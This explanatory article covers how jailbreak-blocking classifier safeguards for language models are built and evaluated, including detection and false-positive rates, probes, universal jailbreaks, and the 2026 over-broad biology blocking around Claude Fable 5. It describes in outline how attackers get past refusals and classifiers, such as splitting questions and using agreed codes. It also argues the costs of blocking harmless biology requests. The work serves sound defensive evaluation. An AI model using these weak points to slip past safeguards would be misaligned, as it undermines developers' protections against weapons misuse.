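# How classifier safeguards against jailbreaks are evaluated

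## Classifier safeguards and the terms used to test them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, including scientific text that could help someone build a weapon. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse.

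Because refusals can fail, some developers add a classifier safeguard as a second barrier. This detector scores each conversation for forbidden content and blocks or reroutes it when the score passes a set level. The language model it protects is called the guarded model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google both run such detectors, mainly to prevent help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluating a classifier safeguard largely means counting the harmless users it stops and the attackers it lets through.

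### Why refusal training has not been enough

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, describes the two ways developers usually teach a model to refuse. They fine-tune it on sample conversations that contain refusals, and they train it further using people's preferences between alternative answers as a reward signal. Both methods change the model's behavior without removing its knowledge.

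*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) gives the standard account of why this fails, which has two parts. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from far more data than its safety training uses, so it may understand a request in a form that the safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) relies on the same diagnosis and adds the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

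Developers can also train a model to refuse attacks that have already succeeded, but this training does not reliably generalize. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first paper on its classifier safeguards, reports that in early experiments it did not carry over reliably from ordinary text to computer code, for example. Anthropic's announcement of that work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that Claude without a classifier blocked only 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the figure is not a guide to ordinary misuse, but it does show that refusal training gave little protection against skilled attackers. Greater general ability has not solved the problem either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found almost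 no correlation between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

A separate classifier avoids part of this problem. Because it has a single task, it has less of a tendency to be helpful that a prompt could exploit, and its developer can retrain or recalibrate it without changing the guarded model. An attacker also has to defeat both the classifier and the guarded model in the same conversation. But the second weakness Wei and colleagues describe remains, because a classifier also learns from a finite set of examples and may miss an attack unlike any of them. Anthropic's researchers do not claim perfect robustness.

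### Where a classifier can sit

An input classifier reads only the user's prompt. It can block a request before the guarded model starts to respond, but it must judge the request without knowing what the model would answer. This is hardest when innocent and malicious users ask for nearly the same thing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how to monitor inputs for cyber misuse at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose that field partly because harmful prompts there look so much like valuable defensive ones. An attacker can also split a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces, so that the question appears only after the guarded model combines them.

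An output classifier examines only the model's answer, not the attacker's prompt. Chat services display answers as the model writes them, so the classifier has to work on unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues' classifier estimates, at every token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off, but the user may already have read part of it. Output classifiers have difficulty with answers that make sense only alongside the prompt, such as those written in an agreed code. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

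An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would, and then scores the growing answer batch by batch, together with the prompt. The existing input classifiers did this well with no special training. The new system used about 50% more computation than the pair because a larger model now had to read every answer.

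A probe is a very small classifier that takes as its input the guarded model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it processes each token, rather than text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Because the guarded model has already computed the activations, a probe adds very little computation. Developers therefore often use one to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more computation, an arrangement called a cascade. While the model is answering, its activations carry information about both the prompt and the answer so far. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests that probes can be harder to bypass than text filters because they use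 the model's own processing. For the same reason, a probe works with only one model, and a developer who replaces the guarded model has to train a new probe.

Companies that hide their models' intermediate reasoning from users can monitor that reasoning too, which Timm and colleagues recommend for cases where the visible answer is disguised. Detectors normally judge one conversation at a time, but a patient user can divide a task into innocuous steps and spread them over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring users' behaviour over time as a separate safeguard.

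### Outcomes, rates and the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, typically between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item. Each item is in truth either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass, which makes four possible outcomes:

- true positive: a harmful item that the classifier flags;
- false negative, or miss: a harmful item that it lets pass;
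- false positive, or false alarm: a harmless item that it flags;
- true negative: a harmless item that it lets pass.

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (true positives divided by all harmful items). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (false positives divided by all harmless items). Because the two rates have different denominators, they need not add up to a fixed total.

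The table below uses invented numbers. One classifier scores 200 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 harmless conversations, and only the threshold changes from row to row.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 300 | 9,700 | 95% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 50 | 9,950 | 85% | 0.5% |
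| 0.8 | 120 | 80 | 5 | 9,995 | 60% | 0.05% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 70 more attacks but also blocks 295 more harmless conversations. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier, because changing the threshold only trades one for the other. A detection rate is therefore uninformative without its false-positive rate, since a classifier that flags everything detects 100% of attacks.

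Some researchers choose a classifier's threshold by first limiting false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers, and kept the one that detected the most while staying within set limits on false alarms. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their probe's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of a validation set of benign traces, which are records of a model working through a task with software tools. Kramár and colleagues instead minimized a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

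How strict such a limit is depends on what the researchers count. Alfano and colleagues report false alarms per trace but detections per chunk, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a trace. A long trace gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm, so a limit of 5% of traces is stricter than a limit of 5% of chunks.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) turned the trade-off into a measure in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. For each type of attack, they found the highest threshold that would have stopped every successful jailbreak, then calculated the share of ordinary requests the classifier would refuse at that threshold. If even one successful jailbreak scores zero, the share is 100%, because the classifier would have to refuse every request to stop it. They considered a defence broken if the share exceeded 5%.

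Companies often publish a third figure, the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues define theirs as the proportion of queries refused. The flag rate is useful for real traffic, where nobody knows the true label of every conversation, because it needs no labels. If nearly all users are harmless, it is close to the false-positive rate. The two rates differ more in an artificial test set. In the middle row of the table, for example, the classifier flags 220 of 10,200 items, which gives a flag rate of 2.2%, while the false-positive rate is 0.5%.

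The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past every safeguard in the system and yield an answer graded harmful. It can be well below the share of attacks that the classifier misses. Suppose that of the 30 misses in the middle row, the guarded model refuses 12 and gives vague or wrong answers to another 8. Then 10 of the 200 attacks succeed, or 5%, although the classifier missed 15%. The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are tested, since including many that would fail anyway makes any safeguard look good. For one of their test sets, Sharma and colleagues removed every prompt that did not draw a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, a version without safety training.

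A person, or more often another language model, decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and this grader also makes errors. Reports describe its errors with the same terms they use for the classifier's. For Timm and colleagues, the false-positive rate is the fraction of failed attacks that their automated grader wrongly counted as successes, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of real jailbreaks that it missed, so neither rate measures how often the safeguard blocks users.

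### Universal jailbreaks and the weapons domains

Much of the research on classifier safeguards concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which in effect turn a guarded model into one with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information.

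They single it out because they think a jailbreak that works once, on one question, gives a novice very little help. They worry less about experts in chemical or biological weapons, who have limited need of a chatbot, than about non-experts whom a model could raise to something like expert ability. For that, they argue, the model's help must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a correct instruction from a plausible error. It must also cover most of the many separate questions that a long technical process raises, and it must be detailed, since general knowledge does not get anyone through a laboratory procedure.

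The same paper quantifies this with a simple model in which an attacker has to complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent and all essential, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6 raised to the number of steps, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and admit that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. The model also leaves out people who already have most of the skills and are stuck at a single step, for whom one good answer might be enough. So the case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is strong for novices and weaker for attackers with some training.

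There is no agreed cut-off for calling a jailbreak "universal". Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority of queries, while Anthropic's public contests required success on every question on a fixed list. Counts of universal jailbreaks therefore can't be compared across studies without checking which definition each study used.

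Anthropic chose weapons domains partly because of the scale of the possible harm and partly because of its own policy. It has committed to putting safeguards in place before it deploys models that could significantly help people make such weapons, and it did this research under that commitment. These domains may also be easier to defend. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a category of misuse is easier to defend against without hurting legitimate users when it has few benign applications, and its testers found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. Good results on biological weapons are therefore poor evidence of how well safeguards work against other kinds of misuse.

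### What a usable safeguard requires

Sharma and colleagues set three requirements for a safeguard. The first is robustness to universal jailbreaks. The second is that the safeguard must be practical to run in a real product, which means it adds little computation and delay, lets answers appear as the model writes them, and raises few false alarms. The third is flexibility, because attackers invent new methods and new hazards emerge. To meet the third requirement, they generated the classifiers' training data from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted content that the developer can revise.

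The first two requirements conflict. Moving the threshold to better meet one makes the other harder to meet, as in the table, and larger classifiers tend to be more accurate but require more computation. It is easy to build a safeguard that meets only one requirement, so a useful test measures both on the same system with the same settings.

### From general filters to single hazards

The earliest of these detectors were general moderation filters, which cover many kinds of unwanted content at once. Sharma and colleagues cite several from 2023, including a content-moderation system by Markov and colleagues and Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that checks both prompts and answers.

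In December 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to stop a model from helping with just one thing, making a bomb, and found that even this narrow problem was hard. They tested safety training, extra training on known attacks, and several existing classifiers, and each failed against at least one type of attack. Their own classifier, which read the prompt along with the answer, did better than the others in many respects but still failed against one known jailbreak.

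Developers of the systems tested since 2025 have kept the narrow scope and put far more work into training data and attack testing. Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's probes in Gemini and the probe that Alfano and colleagues built at Reflection AI target cyber misuse. Each developer has mostly tested its own system with its own questions, thresholds and graders. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare, and recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts.

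## How often harmless requests are blocked

### The false-positive rate and four figures that stand in for it

The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false positives and TN the number of true negatives. To calculate it, evaluators must know which items are harmless and decide what an item is (a prompt, an exchange or a whole conversation), where the items come from and what counts as a flag. In a cascade of classifiers, the definition of a flag can greatly change the rate. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, but the system as a whole refused only 0.05%. Roughly one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal, and the others would have made no difference to the user.

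Published figures seldom meet this definition. Four others often appear in its place.

The flag rate mixes harmful and harmless traffic. If a fraction h of the traffic is harmful, then:

flag rate = h × detection rate + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

The 0.05% is a flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the scores. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes it as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". That wording is imprecise, because the queries weren't labeled as harmful or harmless. But any useful classifier flags harmful items more often than harmless ones, so the false-positive rate on that traffic was almost certainly no higher than the flag rate.

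The added refusal rate is the increase in refusals when a developer adds classifiers to a model that already refuses some requests. It measures how much the classifiers inconvenience users, but it understates how often they are wrong because it leaves out harmless requests that they block and the model would have refused anyway. Sharma and colleagues reported that their chemical-weapons classifiers added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That is only 19 conversations, so the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

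A company can also report the share of sessions in which a safeguard acted at least once. This share rises with session length. If each request had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, about 3.9% of sessions with 40 requests would contain a flag. A session counts only once even if the classifier blocks twenty requests in it, so the share doesn't show how often the worst-affected users are blocked.

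A benchmark of exam questions gives a false-positive rate in the strict sense, because the questions can fairly safely be assumed to be harmless. But real traffic doesn't look like an exam, so the rate on chemistry questions, for example, can be far higher or lower than the rate a typical user encounters.

### One classifier on different populations

Sharma and colleagues measured their chemical-weapons classifiers on four populations.

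| Population | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Added refusals | 0.38 points |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | Added refusals | 3.4 points |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | False-positive rate | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | False-positive rate | 26.05% |

The WildChat set contained 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn conversations that a language model had labeled as chemistry-related with at least 99% confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, 70 conversations in total. The paper treats these conversations as benign, but the filter it describes selected them by topic, so a few of the 70 may have been harmful.

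MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice questions at school and university level. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. The classifiers flagged GPQA's chemistry questions about 17 times as often as MMLU's. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers may not understand chemistry well enough to tell harmless technical content from dangerous content. They found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same robustness, and take this as a sign that the problem will shrink as models improve. But they compared the classifiers at a robustness of only 20%, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier strict enough to deploy.

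An average over all traffic can hide almost all of this. Suppose one conversation in fifty on a chat service is about chemistry. At 3.4 points, those conversations add only 0.07 points to the overall figure, and doubling the 3.4 points would add only another 0.07. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar problem. They set their probe and their text classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat, 0.1%, and the probe still flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

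### Comparing Anthropic's systems

Anthropic has published production figures for seven systems in two papers. The first three rows below come from Sharma and colleagues and the last four from Cunningham and colleagues. Each system except the chemical-weapons classifiers covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that outside attackers tested | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
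| Improved version of the prototype | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers | Added refusals in 5,000 conversations | 0.38 points |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Production queries refused | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Production queries refused | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | Production queries refused | 0.036% |
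| Final system with a probe | Production queries refused | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype for robustness above all, and they call its refusal rate impractically high. Any findings about how well it withstood attack therefore apply to a system that refused nearly half of all traffic. To lower the rate, they wrote a much longer list of permitted content for the training data, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. They also report that the improved version resisted a sample of the attackers' prompts better than the prototype did. This comparison slightly favors the improved version, because the attackers had aimed those prompts at the prototype.

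Readers are most likely to see the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic's summary calls "an 87% drop". The arithmetic is right, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is the increase in the share of conversations refused, beyond what the model already refused, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The second is the share of all queries refused, for a system that covers four kinds of weapon and is used with a later model. The difference between conversations and queries alone matters, because a rate of 0.05% per query would come to about 0.25% per conversation if each conversation contained five queries.

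The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting point. The improved prototype is closer in scope to the 2026 systems, and the fall from its 1.74% is 97%. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, and measured it at 0.073%, which makes the fall 32%. This comparison is probably the fairest, since the paper reports both numbers as shares of production queries refused. It still isn't a controlled experiment, because the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.

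The final system also does not have the lowest refusal rate in its own paper. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less, but used roughly 40 and 8 times as much computation. The final system refuses 14 more queries per 100,000 than the cascade. Anthropic accepted a slightly higher refusal rate to save a great deal of computation, and Cunningham and colleagues reasonably present the system as the best trade-off between robustness, computation and refusals.

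### Why most flags can be false at a very low rate

A rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but its effect on precision, the share of flags that are correct, is less obvious. For example, an invented service might handle a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, with a classifier that detects 95% of harmful exchanges.

| False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged (expected) | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
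|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 9.5 | about 3,800 | 0.25% |

At the lower false-positive rate, 0.05%, about one flag in 54 is correct, and at the higher rate about one in 400. Better detection would hardly help, since catching all ten harmful exchanges would raise precision at the lower rate only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of the lower rate.

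Unlike the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful instead of ten, the same classifier, with its 0.05% false-positive rate, would raise 9,500 correct flags and about 495 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision in use.

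The harm from low precision depends on what the company does with a flag. Cutting off one answer is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, and 500 such interruptions in a million exchanges may be tolerable. Closing an account or reporting someone to the authorities because of one flag would be indefensible at 1.9% precision, because nearly everyone affected would be innocent. Human reviewers of flagged conversations would also spend most of their time on harmless ones.

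### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on June 9, 2026 with much broader classifiers than it had used before. According to the launch post, when the classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and tells users when one occurs. Earlier classifiers had covered a narrow selection of questions related to bioweapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic made most biology and chemistry requests fall back, and described the safeguards as "overly broad" and temporary.

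The post reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) repeated the figure and quoted the company admitting that it might block some benign requests at first. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) described several outside organizations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts. A pseudonymous author tested the classifiers on 120 MMLU questions and reported in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* that they blocked 36% of them.

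That result is compatible with Anthropic's figure. If 4% of all sessions involved biology and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, Anthropic could still truthfully report a figure under 5%. The figure also includes sessions that the classifiers were right to interrupt, and it covers every subject they monitor, so it cannot be converted into a false-positive rate for biology.

The pseudonymous tester, whose method is public, took the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects and sent each question separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43: all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none of the 60 questions in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The blocked questions included one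 on natural selection in giraffes and one on how many phases of a mixture can coexist at equilibrium.

The overall block rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects tested. In the four subjects where any blocking occurred, the classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. The samples are also small. Zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a true rate of several percent, and 15 blocks in 15 questions is compatible with a true rate near 80%. The author emphasizes that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the gap is four questions, and if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. There is much stronger evidence for the broader result that, in June 2026, the classifiers blocked most of the ordinary biology coursework in the test and did not block questions on unrelated subjects.

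The classifiers blocked none of the MMLU computer security questions, although Anthropic reported in its launch post that they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. This is probably because MMLU tests knowledge, whereas Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers to catch exploitation and other offensive tasks. The measured rate can therefore vary greatly within one subject, depending on the type of request.

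### Which label makes a flag false

The test's 36% is presented as a false-positive rate, and the blocks as misfires. But Anthropic said at launch that most biology requests would fall back, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) confirms that the company blocked almost all biology queries on purpose. Under that policy, the classifier was right to flag the question about giraffes, and any mistakes were among the 17 virology, chemistry and medicine questions it let through. The giraffe question was clearly a false positive if the standard is whether an answer could hurt anyone.

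Every false-positive rate depends on whether the labels record that an item falls under the written policy or that answering it would contribute to actual harm. Developers almost always use the policy because it describes content, so a person or a language model can compare a text with it. Harm depends on who is asking, what they do next and what they could have found elsewhere, which usually can't be determined from the text.

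Anthropic's August post sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, a "safety margin" of very likely benign requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution, and clearly benign requests. In the example below, the numbers are invented and all the dual-use requests come from honest scientists.

| Group | Requests | Flagged |
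|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 2 | 2 |
| Dual-use | 98 | 98 |
| Safety margin | 150 | 150 |
| Clearly benign | 750 | 15 |

The same classifier decisions give three different false-positive rates, depending on which requests count as correctly flagged. If every request that the developer means to block counts, including those in the safety margin, the rate is 15 out of 750, or 2%. If only harmful and dual-use requests count, it is 165 out of 900, or 18%. If only requests that would lead to harm count, it is 263 out of 998, or 26%.

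Anthropic does not always use "false positive" in the same way. In a September 2026 document on the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". On a strict reading, that excludes anything in a deliberate safety margin, but the August post describes low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. Neither definition includes blocked requests from a virologist whose work the policy covers, although she may lose more than anyone else. When a company announces fewer false positives, readers need to know whether the classifier became more accurate or the policy changed.

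### The August change

In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for the biology classifier, describing benign uses in much more detail, and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference mainly in everyday health questions, such as understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results, and in biology lessons and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

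The 85% is a relative drop in the number of fallbacks, so it does not give a false-positive rate for either version. If the new classifier misses no more dangerous or dual-use requests than the old one did, and if people kept asking similar questions, then about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. The original classifier's precision, judged by the August policy, would then be at most about 15%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but the post gives no detection rate for either version.

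*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users' complaints throughout the summer that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The over-blocking had become a running joke, and one observer remarked after the update that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

### Broad blocking, for and against

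Anthropic's main argument for blocking broadly is that dangerous and valuable biology look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker can present a weapons project as ordinary research, so a classifier that blocks only obvious weapons questions will miss the attackers who matter most. The August post cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic also concluded from its assessments of Fable 5 that the model could give a malicious actor significant help that they could not find elsewhere.

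Answering a harmful request is also much worse than blocking a harmless one. Suppose it is H times as bad. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + H). If H is a million, that threshold is about one in a million, so a precision of 2% or even 0.25% is no objection to blocking. A fallback makes mistaken blocks less harmful still, because the user gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model. Anthropic adds that the realistic alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology, for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

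Telling users when a request is blocked may mean blocking more harmless requests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement about safeguards that the company had at first run without telling users, and for which it apologized. The company argued that attackers can probe a visible safeguard to find the limits of what it blocks, so making these safeguards visible while keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a time.

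The case against blocking so broadly starts from the same inequality, where H is the harm that a block prevents. For many of the blocked requests, H is close to zero. An attacker gains nothing from a question about natural selection that any school textbook answers, and Opus 4.8 answered every such question in the pseudonymous test anyway. Blocking these questions protected people only to the extent that Anthropic could not yet reliably separate them from dangerous requests. Two months later it could separate most of them, which suggests that much of the original blocking was broad because the classifier was unfinished. That is a fair reason to block broadly for a while, but a poor reason to make it permanent policy.

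Broad blocking also shut out biologists in particular, even though Anthropic writes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good lies in biology and medicine. In the pseudonymous test, Claude Code returned an error instead of falling back to the older model, and the test's author warns that one such error can halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together. When outside evaluators cannot get answers to biology questions, they also cannot check what the model can do in the field where its developer considers it most dangerous.

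Based on the published evidence, the launch policy was defensible if the alternative was a delay of months, but outsiders can't verify that it was. The continued blocking of professional research is harder to judge because dangerous and valuable requests may have identical wording. Information about the person asking can help separate such requests, whereas improving the classifier can't.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the public model, Fable, keeps strong biology safeguards, and biomedical research organizations can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model offered under restricted access. Verification will complicate later comparisons of false-positive rates. As professional biologists move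 to the restricted model, the rate on Fable's remaining traffic should fall even if the classifier doesn't change, because the people it blocked most often will no longer be counted.

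## How many attacks are caught at a fixed rate of false alarms

Adjusting a classifier's threshold to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms. To compare two classifiers fairly, evaluators choose the false alarm rate they will accept, set each classifier's threshold to that rate, and then count the attacks each one catches.

Comparing detectors at different false alarm rates can reverse their ranking. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares several detectors, including Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a probe that Fomin trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. At its default threshold, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, against 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. With a threshold strict enough to lower its false alarm rate to 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks.

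| Detector | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks it caught | Jailbreaks the probe caught at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard | 3.0% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 4.4% | 60.0% | 62.7% |

PromptGuard 2 is the better choice for a service that can tolerate four false alarms per thousand harmless prompts. The comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage, because Fomin tested it only on datasets left out of its training, while the other detectors may have been trained on some of them.

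The judge in the last row is an ordinary language model instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe. It has no threshold to adjust, so its error rates depend on the wording of the instructions. Fomin tried four wordings on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in emails or documents for an AI system to read. One wording caught 11% of them and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%.

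Developers of open guard models often report an F1 score instead, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses F1 to compare Alibaba's guard model with its rivals. F1 does not hold the false alarm rate constant, and it changes with the share of attacks in the test set. Qwen3Guard also has a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. These modes act as two thresholds for one model, and either can score higher depending on a benchmark's labels for borderline cases.

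### The limits Anthropic's researchers set

Sharma and colleagues set two other limits on false alarms for their chemical-weapons classifiers, in addition to the 0.5% limit on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, and false alarms could rise by at most 5% on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Among the threshold pairs that met these limits, they chose the one that performed best on their own jailbreak dataset. Choosing thresholds on the attacks used for testing overstates the classifiers' performance, but the bias is probably small with only two thresholds and thousands of attempts.

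Cunningham and colleagues used a single, much tighter limit, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. For the first stage of their two-stage cascade, they instead set the threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known red-team attacks. They could tolerate more false alarms at that stage because a flag only sends the exchange, about 10% of traffic in their case, to a second classifier.

Limiting the false alarm rate on one dataset does not determine the rate on other data. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two systems to the same 0.1% false alarm rate on WildChat, one with separate input and output classifiers and the other with an exchange classifier. In production, the system with separate classifiers refused nearly twice as large a share of queries as the exchange classifier. The two systems protected different models, which may explain part of the gap.

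With a fixed limit on false alarms, better training on harmless material also raises the detection rate. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers were over 40% more robust when the training data included examples generated from the list of permitted content than when it didn't. They think the classifiers learned from these examples to recognize the harmless queries used for calibration. If those queries score lower, the developer can lower the threshold without exceeding the limit, so the classifier catches more attacks.

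### The automated test of 2025

Sharma and colleagues' main automated test used ten questions about chemical weapons. They fine-tuned an input classifier and an output classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They produced attacks on the ten questions by combining published jailbreak techniques, new techniques that Anthropic's testers had found while attacking prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and rewording.

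They then removed attempts that drew no harmful answer even from a helpful-only model, and attempts that changed the question so much that the answer no longer resembled the answer to the original. From the rest, they set apart 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training data, including entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to get around classifiers.

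With safety training alone, 86% of the held-out attempts succeeded. With both classifiers, fewer than 5% did, or up to 284 attempts. The researchers also tested three safeguards that needed no fine-tuning, each using Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier. One received only instructions, one reasoned step by step before deciding, and one received 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three, while adding the fewest refusals on real traffic and the least computation. Because they did better on both kinds of error, the comparison holds even without matched false-positive rates.

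These attacks were "held-out" only in that their techniques were new. They concerned the same ten questions, and the output classifier did better on them than on familiar attacks. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. An output classifier does not receive the prompt, so a new way of asking does not make the answer unfamiliar to it. The new attacks also tended to make the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. The test is therefore good evidence of how the input classifier handles new techniques, but much weaker evidence for the output classifier.

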